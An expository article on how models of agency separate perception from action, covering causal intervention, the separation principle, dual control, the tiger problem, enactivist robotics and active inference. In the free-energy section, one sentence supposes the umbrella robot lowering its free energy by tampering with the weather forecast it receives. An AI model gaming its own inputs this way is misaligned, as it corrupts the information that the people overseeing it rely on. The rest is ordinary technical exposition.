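# Perception and action in artificial agents: how models of agency separate what an agent brings about from what it observes

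## What does it mean for an artificial agent to perceive and to act?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives information about its surroundings and acts in them. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* gives as examples people, robots, dogs, worms, corporations and programs that buy and sell. To perceive is to receive signals from sensors, and to act is to send commands to actuators such as motors. Sensors and actuators can both be noisy or broken. The distinction between perceiving and acting hardly needs a theory for a chess program. It gets harder because an agent's acts are also events in the world, which alter what the agent perceives later and can carry information about things they did not cause.

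A robot deciding whether to take an umbrella illustrates most of this, with numbers from an example in *Sequential Decisions* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023). It rains on 30% of days. The robot cannot observe the coming weather, only a forecast of "sunny", "cloudy" or "rainy". The forecast is "rainy" on 60% of days when it rains and on 10% of dry days. After seeing the forecast, the robot takes the umbrella or leaves it at home.

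The forecast is a percept, or observation, which is a signal the agent receives. Taking the umbrella is an action, which is a signal the agent emits or, more broadly, whatever the model treats as the agent's free choice. The weather is a hidden state, a fact the agent does not perceive directly but that may influence its percepts, its actions or both. Over many days the robot builds up a history, the alternating record of its actions and percepts so far. A policy gives the next action, or the probabilities of the next action, for each history. For a single morning, with three possible forecasts and two choices under each, there are eight deterministic policies. An environment model gives the probability of the next percept for each history and action.

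The robot scores 100 points for a dry walk without the umbrella, 20 for a dry walk with it, 70 for a rainy walk with it, and 0 for a rainy walk without it. The best of the eight policies is to take the umbrella only when the forecast is "rainy", which earns 77 points on average. Without a forecast, the robot would do best to always leave the umbrella at home, which earns 70 on average. The percept is therefore worth 7 points, and it has this value only because it changes what the robot does. Since the best action is the same for "sunny" and "cloudy", a cheaper sensor that couldn't distinguish them would work equally well for this robot.

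The designer writes down a probability table for the weather and another for the forecast given the weather, but none for the umbrella. Poole and Mackworth leave the umbrella decision to the planner, the procedure that searches for the best policy. Formally, then, an action is a variable with no assigned probability, because the agent will choose its value. Several of the puzzles about agency start when a model does assign a probability to the agent's own action.

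### The interaction loop

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, give the usual picture from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and reward. Agent and environment take turns. The agent selects an action; the environment responds with a new situation and a reward, a number whose total the agent tries to make as large as possible. In their version the situation contains everything about the past that matters for the future. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, drop that assumption and keep very little else. They fix a finite set of actions and a finite set of percepts, each with at least two members. Two functions then make up the loop:

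- Agent: π(aₜ | a₁e₁ … aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁), the probability of the next action aₜ given the history so far.
- Environment: μ(eₜ | a₁e₁ … aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁aₜ), the probability of the next percept eₜ given that history and the action just taken.

Multiplying these terms gives the probability of a whole history. The function π is a policy. μ has the same form whether it describes the real environment or the agent's model of it, which can be wrong.

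Abel and colleagues point out that exchanging the set of actions and the set of percepts turns every environment into an agent and every agent into an environment. An environment is a function from histories ending in an action to probabilities of percepts. After the swap, it is a function from histories ending in a percept to probabilities of actions, which is the definition of an agent. It does not matter who moves first, because their definition of a history allows either order. In the umbrella example, the weather service and the sky together count as an agent that receives umbrellas and emits forecasts. The two definitions allow the sky to perceive the robot, though nobody supposes that it does. The symmetry is useful because it lets one measure serve both for an agent's control over its percepts (empowerment) and for its responsiveness to them (plasticity).

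The asymmetry has to come instead from choices that the model's builder makes before any signal passes. Sutton and Barto describe the agent as the learner and decision maker, and they send the reward in only one direction. In the umbrella problem, the builder creates the asymmetry by leaving out the table.

The agent and environment in a particular loop can also differ greatly in how large a model they need, even though the definitions treat them the same. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) separates three prediction problems: percepts given actions, actions given percepts, and the combined record of both as it actually unfolds. In its example, one action replaces a hidden bit (0 or 1) with a fair coin flip, another holds the bit fixed, and each percept is a noisy reading of it. A model needs infinitely many states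 to predict the readings under every possible sequence of actions, because each new reading in a long run of holding can shift the odds on the bit to a new value. But when the actions come from a controller with three memory states that holds the bit once or twice and then resets it, finite models suffice for both the controller and the combined record. So a compact model learned from an agent's own experience may describe only what that agent and its environment do together, and may be wrong about the effects of actions the agent never takes.

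### Seeing an action and setting it

A model can treat an action a in two ways when predicting x. Conditioning, written P(x | a), means updating beliefs about x after learning that a happened. This is ordinary conditional probability, the probability of x and a together divided by the probability of a. Intervention, written P(x | do(a)), means setting a from outside, which removes the influence of its usual causes.

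The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates intervention with a gas grill. Normally the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. If somebody forces the flame to low by other means while the gas is on high, the modeller replaces the equation for the flame with the value "low" and leaves the other equations alone. The meat comes out rare but the gas level stays high, because the intervention changes the flame's effects and not its causes.

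In a causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, intervening on a variable removes the arrows into it. Making an agent respond to its percepts instead adds arrows into its actions. In Pearl's (2009) *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, for example, the modeller gives a sprinkler the policy "off if it rains" by adding an arrow from rain to sprinkler, which an intervention on the sprinkler would remove.

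Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, put an agent's choice into a graph with three variables: a hidden state s, an action a and a percept e. The hidden state influences both the action and the percept, and the action influences the percept. The joint probability is therefore

P(s, a, e) = P(s) P(a | s) P(e | s, a).

To intervene on a, delete the factor P(a | s). Summing over the hidden states then gives two formulas:

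P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s | a)

P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s)

Conditioning and intervention differ only in the last factor. The action can change the estimate of the hidden state under conditioning but not under intervention.

The umbrella example shows how much this can matter. Let s be the weather, a whether the robot takes the umbrella, and e whether it comes home wet. Under its best policy, the robot takes the umbrella on 60% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. The textbook example has no figures for getting wet, so suppose that rain always soaks the robot if it has no umbrella and soaks it half the time if it has one. A neighbour who sees the robot leave, but not the forecast, can infer that the chance of rain is 0.72 on umbrella days and 0.16 on the others. If someone intervenes, for example a housemate who hands over or hides the umbrella whatever the forecast, the chance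 of rain stays at 0.3.

| Probability of coming home wet | Umbrella taken | Umbrella left |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning, P(wet \| a) | 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.36 | 0.16 × 1 = 0.16 |
| Intervention, P(wet \| do(a)) | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |

In the first row, the umbrella is associated with more than twice the risk of a soaking, while in the second it halves the risk. Both rows are correct. The neighbour should use the first to bet on whether the robot will come home wet, and the housemate should use the second to decide whether to give the robot the umbrella.

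For the robot itself, conditioning and intervention agree as long as it remembers the forecast. Once "rainy" is in its history, the chance of rain is 0.72 whether or not it takes the umbrella, because the weather influences its choice only through the forecast. In general, the two agree when the history accounts for every route from the hidden state to the action, but they can differ when there is another route. For example, if damp air before rain made the robot's gripper close more readily, and the robot had no humidity sensor, its grip on the umbrella would give evidence about the weather that its percepts do not.

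Such hidden routes are common when one agent learns by watching another. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a clinic with two treatments. Patients' ages are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the physicians give the oldest fifth treatment 0 and everyone else treatment 1. Under treatment 0, patients recover if their age is below 0.4. Under treatment 1, the threshold is lower by a fixed amount, taken here to be 0.2. The clinic's records show that 25% of patients on treatment 1 recover and none on treatment 0. Yet 40% of patients would recover if everyone received treatment 0, and only 20% if everyone received treatment 1. An agent that saw treatments and outcomes but not ages would pick the worse treatment if it ranked them by recorded recovery rates, and more records of the same kind would only make it more confident. Causal modelling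 in the tradition of Bareinboim and Pearl guards against this error by giving the action its own mechanism, which represents whoever chose the treatments when the data were collected. Standard reinforcement-learning models omit that mechanism.

### Agents outside and inside their world

A dualistic agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who plays a video game by pressing buttons and seeing pixels, and never has to reason about himself. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable ideal of a learning agent, is also dualistic. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about and acts in. The paper's example is Emmy, who has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and modify herself, and is made of the same kind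 of stuff as everything around her. The robot with the damp-sensitive gripper is slightly closer to Emmy than Alexei is. Which action Emmy takes is a fact about her world, so it is unclear what it means for her to compare that action with others she will not take. Everitt and colleagues make part of this precise. In their model, the hidden state includes facts about the agent that it does not know, and its beliefs include probabilities for its own future actions. Those probabilities are its self-model, and they supply the table missing from the umbrella problem. The agent must give every available action a positive probability, because it cannot condition on an event of probability zero.

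### Three difficulties

The loop classifies signals by whether they enter or leave the agent. This doesn't settle whether perceiving and acting can be separated as activities inside the agent. A robot might open a cupboard, for example, only to find out what is in it. *Sequential Decisions* calls such actions information-seeking and treats them mathematically like any others, since most actions both change the world and affect what the agent will observe. An engineer might build one module that estimates the state of the world and another that chooses what to do, or a single process might have to do both. The functions π and μ are compatible with either design.

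Another difficulty is whether an agent should treat its own act as evidence. For example, should a robot count its own reaching for an umbrella as a sign of rain? Evidential decision theory evaluates actions with P(e | a), and causal decision theory uses P(e | do(a)). Defenders of the two theories agree on how to calculate these probabilities but disagree about which should guide a choice. An agent can also make a simpler mistake by inferring a hidden state, such as rain, from a choice that the state did not influence.

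The loop also takes the boundary between agent and environment as given. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, including a robot's motors and sensors and an animal's muscles. The boundary therefore marks the limit of the agent's control rather than its knowledge, since an agent may know exactly how its rewards arise and still be unable to change how they arise. But applying this rule requires already knowing what the agent is. Sutton and Barto illustrate the problem with an exercise about driving, in which they ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of several ways to define the actions: as movements of the pedals and steering wheel, tyre torques, muscle twitches or choices of destination.

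Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries. For a learning program built on a neural network, the agent could include the whole network and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers, and even the optimal policy can change with the choice. They argue that whether a system is the source of its own actions also depends on which variables the modeller puts in the causal graph. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of a frame, and any proof, to later work. The driving example does support part of their argument, because the twitch of a leg muscle happens inside the agent if the boundary is at the pedals but is an action if the boundary is at the nerves.

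## Can perceiving and acting be built as separate stages?

An engineer could build the umbrella robot from two modules, one that turns the forecast into a probability of rain and one that turns that probability into a choice. Splitting the work this way doesn't make the robot's choices any worse, because its actions don't affect the forecast it receives. In the 1960s control theorists proved a stronger result of the same kind for machines that have to estimate and steer at the same time. The assumptions behind that result fail when an agent has to act to find something out. Some roboticists and psychologists also argue that the two-stage picture is wrong even as a starting point.

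### The separation principle

Suppose a motor pushes a cart along a track while random gusts disturb it, and a noisy sensor measures its position. Let x be the hidden state (the cart's position and velocity), u the action (the push) and y the percept (the reading). Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, writes systems of this type as

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + w

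y = Cx + v

The matrices A, B and C describe how the cart moves by itself, how a push affects it and what the sensor measures. The gusts w and sensor errors v are Gaussian noise, with covariances W and V. The designer wants the policy with the lowest expected value of

J = ½ x(T)ᵀSx(T) + ½ ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt,

which penalises squared distance from the target and squared effort up to a final time T. Engineers call this the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem.

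If the controller could see the state, the best action would be u = −Kx, a push back towards the target in proportion to the deviation. The gain K equals R⁻¹BᵀP, where P comes from working backwards from the final time:

−dP/dt = Q + AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP, with P(T) = S.

Since the state is hidden, the controller needs an estimate x̂. The best one is the average of x given all the readings so far, and the Kalman–Bucy filter computes it continuously:

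dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂), with L = MCᵀV⁻¹.

The first two terms predict the motion from the model and the cart's own push. The last term corrects this prediction using the difference between the actual and predicted sensor readings. M is the covariance of the estimation error, so corrections are large when the estimate is uncertain and small when the sensor is noisy.

The separation principle is the theorem that u = −Kx̂ is then the best possible policy. Replacing an unknown state with its estimate in this way is called certainty equivalence. One team could design K from the costs while another designs L from the sensor noise, and neither would need the other's information. The two modules are still connected when they run, because the filter needs the push u as an input.

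Lee's proof begins by rewriting the expected cost as a constant plus ½ E ∫ (u + Kx)ᵀR(u + Kx) dt, which measures how far the controller departs from what it would do if it could see everything. Splitting x into the estimate and an error, and averaging over the error, turns the integrand into

(u + Kx̂)ᵀR(u + Kx̂) + tr(KᵀRKM).

Choosing u = −Kx̂ makes the first term zero. The second is the price of not knowing the state, and no action can lower it, because M obeys an equation that does not contain u:

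dM/dt = AM + MAᵀ + W − MCᵀV⁻¹CM.

A push moves the cart and the estimate of its position by the same amount, so the error in the estimate doesn't change. The cart is equally easy to locate anywhere on the track.

The Gaussian assumption matters less than the problem's name suggests. *Mean Field approach to stochastic control with partial information* (2019) proves the same result for an initial state with any distribution, and attributes it to the linear dynamics, linear observations and quadratic cost. Gaussian noise mainly makes the filter easy to compute. The claim that actions do not affect the error needs more care. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (Georgiou and Lindquist, 2011) reports that early proofs often assumed it. It needs proof, even though the cancellation looks obvious, because a nonlinear policy makes the readings non-Gaussian, and it takes further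 argument to rule out that such a policy extracts extra information from them. Any delay between a reading and the action that uses it removes this difficulty, so it does not arise in the usual discrete-time version.

### Actions that gather information

The result no longer holds when a sensor works better in some places than in others, as many do. Corva (2026) gives a small example in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*. An agent's expected position is 0, and after its next move, but before the next reading, its uncertainty about its position will have variance 2. The sensor's noise variance is 1 + x², so it is most accurate at the origin. If the agent stays, the reading reduces the variance to about 0.67. If it moves to position 2, the reading reduces the variance only to about 1.43. Staying therefore gains 0.55 nats of information,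 while moving gains 0.17 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The dynamics and observation map are still linear and the noise is still Gaussian, but the action now affects how much the agent learns.

The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum studied such problems in 1960 and 1961 under the name dual control, because a controller facing an uncertain process must both direct and probe it. In 1974 Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse gave a condition under which probing is pointless. They claimed that for linear dynamics and quadratic cost, with any kind of sensor, certainty equivalence (acting as if the state estimate were exact) is optimal exactly when past actions do not affect the covariance of the estimation error.

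Certainty equivalence is optimal when actions have no effect on the estimation error, but Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found that this condition isn't necessary. In their counterexample, the sensor returns nothing at the first step and only the sign of the state at the second. The initial estimate is zero, so certainty equivalence recommends no push. A push would make the next sign easier to guess and therefore less informative, so doing nothing is also the best way to learn. Separation holds here because control and learning happen to call for the same action.

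Usually they conflict. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, study a system whose next state is ax + bu plus noise, where the controller does not know b, the strength of its own actions. Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of its belief about b, and let the cost be the squared next state plus U times the squared action. A certainty-equivalent controller treats μ as the truth. A cautious controller minimises the expected cost of the next step:

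- Certainty-equivalent: u = −aμx / (U + μ²)
- Cautious: u = −aμx / (U + μ² + σ²)

Suppose a, x, μ, U and the noise variance are all 1 and σ² is 9, so that even the direction of an action's effect is very uncertain. The certainty-equivalent action is −0.5. Its expected cost, leaving out the noise, is 2.75, compared with 1 for doing nothing. The cautious action is −0.09, and its expected cost is 0.91. But such a small action reveals little about b. The variance of the belief about b falls only from 9 to 8.4, compared with 2.8 after the certainty-equivalent action. With greater uncertainty, the cautious controller acts even less and gains even less information, and in the extreme it stops acting altogether. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon.

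A dual controller looks at least two steps ahead and uses what it will learn from the first action to plan the second. In Klenske and Hennig's example, the expected cost is lowest at an input on either side of zero, so a push of the right size in either direction is better than none. Even in this one-dimensional problem the expected cost has no closed form, so they estimate it by sampling. Exact solutions exist in special cases. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, derives one for a linear system with a single input, unknown input strengths and worst-case disturbances. The optimal policy adds a random term to its actions while data are scarce. Once this exploration has produced enough data, the policy becomes certainty-equivalent, and estimation and control can then be separated.

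### The tiger problem

The best-known small example comes from *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), a paper on partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent cannot see the full situation. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger equally likely to be behind either one. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and lets it hear the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Listening doesn't affect the tiger, so it is useful only for the information it provides.

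If both doors are equally likely to be safe, opening one has an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. After one report the agent can be 85% sure which door is safe, and opening it has an expected reward of 8.5 − 15 = −6.5. After two agreeing reports its confidence is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and the expected reward rises to about +6.7. These figures leave out the penalty for listening. An agent that treated its best guess as the truth would open the door after the first report, when the expected reward is still negative.

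Conflicting reports cancel out, so a sensible policy is to wait until one side has a fixed number more reports than the other. The results below assume that the task ends when a door opens and that future payoffs are not discounted.

| Lead required | Chance of opening the safe door | Average payoff at the door | Average number of listens | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | −6.5 | 1.0 | −7.5 |
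| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 9.9 | 5.7 | 4.2 |

For an agent with a lead of two, opening at once is worth 6.7, but listening again and waiting for a lead of three is worth about 7.8. If the agent went deaf, its belief about the tiger would stay the same, but it should open immediately. The right action therefore depends on how well the agent will be able to perceive later as well as on what it believes now. The cart's controller does not have this dependence, because its gain K does not involve the sensor noise.

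A weaker separation still holds. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) describes an estimator that passes on the whole probability distribution over states, and a controller that acts on it. In the tiger example, the distribution is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. More detail about the history would not improve the controller's choice. So an engineer can build one module for perceiving and another for acting, but cannot design the second without a model of the first. Finding the best controller of this kind is also much harder, because it must specify an action for every possible distribution.

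### Robots without a central model

Shakey, a mobile robot developed at the Stanford Research Institute from the late 1960s to 1972, ran the stages in sequence. A sensing program turned camera images into a model of the room, a planner used the model to search for a series of actions that would reach the goal, and an execution program carried them out. Roboticists call this design sense-plan-act. Shakey's builders furnished its rooms with large, plain blocks that its vision program could recognise. In a less orderly place, a robot with this design may spend a long time building a model that is out of date by the time the planner finishes.

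In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks at MIT divided the work by activity instead. In his subsumption architecture, one layer steers the robot away from obstacles, another makes it wander and a third sends it towards distant places. Each layer connects sensors to motors and can work without the layers above it, though a higher layer can override signals in a lower one. Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that such robots need no central model, since they can check the world itself whenever they need to know something. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, quote his slogan that "the world is its own best model". The layers still have inputs and outputs, but Brooks removed the common description of the world through which all information had to pass between the sensors and the motors.

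Such robots can succeed partly because of how people arrange the world. *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) gives the example of tongue depressors in a hospital. Nobody can see whether a tongue depressor is sterile, but staff keep clean ones in paper wrappers and throw used ones in the bin, so anyone can tell whether one is sterile by where it is. An agent there doesn't need to remember each instrument's past. But it depends on other people following the rules, and it would mistake a contaminated instrument in a wrapper for a sterile one.

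The psychologist James Gibson had made a related claim about animals in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979). He held that animals perceive affordances, which are possibilities for action such as a gap to pass through or a surface to stand on. An adult can climb a step that a baby can't, so one cannot list affordances without knowing the perceiver's body. Gibson also thought that animals perceive affordances directly, without first building a neutral description of the scene. Agre and Horswill accept that affordances are important but reject the idea that animals perceive them directly. They expect a causal account of how perception works, and they regard the categories of perception as largely cultural.

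People move their heads, refocus and walk around things to see them. Ruzena Bajcsy's *Active Perception* (1988) proposes treating perception as a problem of controlling the sensors, with each movement depending on what the system has worked out so far. This fits easily into dual control. A camera that turns towards a blurred object acts to get information, as the agent does when it listens for the tiger, and a designer could still give the camera a separate estimator and controller.

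In 2001, Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë made the stronger claim that seeing consists in practical mastery of how sensory input changes with movement. For example, when the eyes turn left, the image of a still object shifts to the right. If they are right, perception cannot be a stage that finishes before action begins, because a signal becomes a perception of something only through knowledge about acting. Research in this tradition is called enactivism, and its supporters disagree about how much internal representation to allow.

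*Artificial Interactionism* (2022) applies the criticism to AI. It quotes Russell and Norvig's leading textbook, which describes an agent as a function from sequences of percepts to actions, and objects that this treats percepts as finished before cognition begins. The paper's own design reverses the loop, so the agent first tries something and then takes the outcome as input. But a function from percepts to actions does not specify the agent's internal design, and a robot built on Brooks's principles also computes such a function.

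### The kitten experiment

Enactivists often cite an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They used ten pairs of kittens, most of which had lived in darkness until they were 8 to 12 weeks old. Each pair spent three hours a day in a lit cylinder with striped walls. One kitten walked in a harness attached to a pivoting bar. The other rode in a gondola at the opposite end, and the bar carried it through the same turns. Both received similar visual stimulation, but only the walking kitten's movements determined what the pair saw. Between sessions the kittens returned to the dark.

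Held and Hein then placed each kitten on a raised bridge over a glass surface, with a pattern just below the glass on one side and far below it on the other. The kittens that had walked stepped down on the shallow side in all 12 of their trials. The carried kittens chose each side about equally often. They also failed to stretch out their paws when lowered towards a surface. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, they performed normally.

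The most obvious explanation is that an animal has to move itself to learn to see depth, but a carried kitten might also have paid less attention to its surroundings or learned not to respond to them. In 1970, Hein and colleagues let kittens use one eye while walking and the other while being carried. Each kitten then avoided the drop only with the eye it had used while walking, which rules out a general reluctance to act on what it saw. Its attention could still have differed between walking and being carried. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues gave carried kittens something to attend to. Some watched toy cars race round a track, and others could drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one without walking, while kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing interesting to watch did not.

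Later studies on people were also mixed. Held's group found that volunteers adapted to distorting prisms when they walked but not when someone pushed them in a wheelchair, but several other laboratories found adaptation without active movement. The evidence suggests that self-produced movement is a good way to learn to see, though perhaps not the only one. Even if kittens had to move themselves to learn to see, movement might not be part of seeing itself, so O'Regan and Noë's claim about what seeing consists in would need a further argument.

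### What internal models are for

Brooks's robots did well at tasks where everything relevant was in front of the sensors. Sensing its surroundings does not help an agent reason about a holiday next month, a key in another building or a bridge not yet built. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called such problems "representation-hungry" in 1994, because the agent has to respond to something absent, merely possible or even impossible. By the late 1990s many roboticists had settled on mixed designs, with fast reactive behaviours at the bottom, a slow planner at the top and a layer in between that selected which behaviours to run. These designs brought back the planner, but the robot no longer had to wait for it before every movement.

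A prediction can also be accurate without being useful for action. Rafiee and Sutton use an example from Goddu and colleagues, in which a system learns from video that traffic lights go from green to yellow to red. It can predict the sequence perfectly without having learned how to trigger a crossing signal or what to do when the light breaks. This is an argument against learning only by watching. It is a much weaker argument against internal models, since an agent could work out both things from a model that includes the effects of actions. Rafiee and Sutton list such models among the AI methods that capture part of what enactivists want.

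In *An enactivist-inspired mathematical model of cognition* (2022), Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle examine how much of the mathematics can be kept if one starts from enactivism. They take as axioms that brain, body and environment form one system, and that an agent's past interactions explain its current behavior without contentful representations. Their basic object is a set of states with transitions between them, where each transition has a sensory signal and a motor signal. The same kind of object describes both the agent and the world, and coupling the two gives the whole system.

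The central notion is sufficiency. A way of grouping states is sufficient if the current group and the next signal always determine the next group. For example, suppose a robot moves around a ring of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, with lamps in cells 0 and 3. It can step either way and sense only whether a lamp is present. Grouping the cells into "lamp" and "dark" is insufficient because a clockwise step from cell 1 leads to another dark cell, while one from cell 2 leads to a lamp. Splitting the dark cells into those just after a lamp and those just before one makes the grouping sufficient. The resulting three groups are enough to predict everything the robot will sense, though the two lamps remain indistinguishable.

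Weinstein and colleagues prove that every grouping has exactly one coarsest sufficient refinement. They interpret this refinement as the world that the agent's activity brings forth. In the example, that world has three places, although an outside observer counts six. An agent that only has to reach a goal may need even fewer distinctions. To find a lamp, the robot can keep walking clockwise until it senses one, so it only needs to distinguish "lamp" from "dark". For such goals there may be more than one best refinement, so different agents can be well adapted to the same demands in different ways.

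These groups serve much the same purpose as an estimator's output, because they keep what the past implies about the future and drop the rest. The paper also connects sufficiency to the information states that roboticists already use for planning. An enactivist can reply that the groups exist in the observer's description and that nothing inside the robot has to represent them. This disagreement about what a representation is makes little difference to an engineer, who in either case has to give the robot enough memory to tell the three groups apart.

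### Learned robot controllers

Recent robot models have made it possible to address this question again, now through experiments. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and produces motor commands. Google DeepMind introduced the term in 2023 with RT-2, which generates commands the way a language model generates words. Engineers do not specify where perception ends and action begins in such a model. The alternative is to train a world model, which predicts the result of each possible command, and have a separate planner use those predictions to choose a command.

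Assran, Bardes and colleagues compared the two approaches in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They first trained a network to encode video, using more than a million hours of footage and no robot actions. They then froze this network and trained a second one, on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, to predict how the encoded image changes when the arm moves. A planner searches for commands whose predicted outcome is close to an image of the goal. In tests at two laboratories, this system picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. Octo, a model that imitates demonstrations directly, succeeded in 15% and 10%. Both systems always succeeded when the arm only had to reach a position.

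So a perceptual stage that learned without acting can support competent action, at least after a second stage has learned what actions do. The comparison does not show that separation caused the difference, because the two systems also differed in size and training data. Having a world model does not guarantee success either. In the same study, Cosmos, which predicts full video frames, never placed the cup and needed about four minutes to plan each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2.

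The company Physical Intelligence tested a different division in *π0.5* (2025). Its robot model first writes a short description of the next step, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the movements with the same network. The complete model did best on household tasks, better even than a version in which a person supplied the steps. The second-best version skipped the written step when running but had learned from the same examples of steps during training. The worst version took its steps from GPT-4, a general language model with no training on the robot's data. In this case, most of the benefit of a planning stage came from training it together with the movements, and using a separately designed planner made performance worse.

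Neither study tests the situation in which, in theory, separating perception from action fails. The V-JEPA 2 planner ranks commands only by how close they should bring the scene to the goal image, so a better view alone does not raise a movement's rank. A fair test would hide the object and penalize the robot for looking, as the tiger problem penalizes listening.

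## Can one principle drive both perception and action?

A dual controller needs both probabilities for what is true and a measure of how bad each outcome is. Since the mid-2000s the neuroscientist Karl Friston has argued that an agent doesn't need both. On this view, perceiving and acting both reduce free energy, a number that measures roughly how poorly an agent's percepts fit its model of the world. Active inference is a method for building or modelling agents on this basis. The free energy principle is the much broader claim that anything able to keep itself distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were reducing free energy. An engineer can use active inference without accepting the principle.

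### Free energy

Let x be a hidden state, y a percept and p(x, y) the probability that the agent's model gives to the two together. The surprise of a percept is −ln p(y), which is large when the model gave that percept a low probability. Computing it exactly means summing over every possible hidden state, which is usually too much work. The agent therefore keeps an approximate belief q(x) and works with the free energy

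F = −ln p(y) + D[q(x) ‖ p(x | y)].

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's belief is from the one Bayes' rule would give. D is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise. The agent can calculate F without knowing D or the surprise, because their sum equals the average of ln q(x) − ln p(x, y) under its own belief. The name "free energy" comes from an analogy with physics, but F is not a physical energy, as *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) points out.

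The umbrella robot's model assigns the forecast "rainy" a probability of 0.25, so the forecast's surprise is 1.39. If the robot sees this forecast and still believes that the chance of rain is 30%, its free energy is 1.77. Updating the belief to 72% removes the divergence and lowers the free energy to 1.39, the minimum for any belief. To lower it further, the robot would have to change the percept, for example by tampering with the forecast. A forecast other than "rainy" has a probability of 0.75 and a surprise of 0.29.

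*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, describes perception and action as two ways to lower free energy. Perception changes the belief while the percept stays fixed, and action produces new percepts that agree better with what the agent expected.

Elizabeth Anscombe had already drawn a similar distinction in *Intention* (1957). She imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If a list doesn't match the basket, the shopper should change the basket, while the detective should change the list. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief should fit the world, while a desire is for the world to fit it. Active inference replaces both with predictions, which can be made to match the world in either way, so something has to determine whether the agent responds to a mismatch by changing its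 prediction or by changing the world.

### Which side gives way

In active inference, this depends on precision, the inverse of variance. Suppose an agent expects its body temperature to be 37 degrees, with precision 3, and its sensor reads 35, with precision 1. If m is its belief about the temperature and y is the reading, then apart from a constant

F = ½ × 3 × (m − 37)² + ½ × 1 × (y − m)².

The belief that minimises F is the average of 37 and 35 weighted by precision, which is (3 × 37 + 1 × 35) / 4 = 36.5. This belief is still 1.5 degrees above the reading, but changing it would only increase F. A higher reading would reduce F, so the agent shivers or moves towards a heater.

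| Step | Reading | Belief | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before updating | 35 | 37 | 2.0 |
| After updating the belief | 35 | 36.5 | 1.5 |
| After warming by one degree | 36 | 36.5 | 0.5 |
| After updating again | 36 | 36.75 | 0.375 |
| At the expected temperature | 37 | 37 | 0 |

The agent also has to know that shivering raises the reading, or have a reflex that relies on this effect. Free energy specifies which way the percept should change, but the agent needs a model of what actions do to work out which action would change it that way.

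Now suppose the agent trusts its senses fully and gives its expectation no weight. Its belief moves to 35, the error disappears, F is zero and nothing drives it to act, so it keeps getting colder while its beliefs stay accurate. This happens only when the expectation has no weight, however precise the sensor is. If the sensor's precision grew without limit while the expectation kept its precision of 3, the belief would approach 35 but F would approach 6, and warming up would still reduce F.

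So the number 3 has to represent both how sure the agent is that its temperature is 37 and how strongly it is driven to make it 37. The control theorists' cart represents these separately, with an estimate from the filter and a penalty from the cost function. An estimate of 36.5 is sensible if the 37 comes from past readings, but if the 37 is a goal, the estimate is biased toward what the agent wants, and an agent that used it to decide whether it needed a doctor would underestimate the danger.

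### Planning ahead

Newer versions of active inference largely avoid this problem by attaching the goal to future percepts. The agent estimates the present state in the ordinary way and then compares plans, meaning sequences of actions, by their expected free energy G. One common form is

G = −E[ln p\*(y)] − E[D[q(x | y) ‖ q(x)]].

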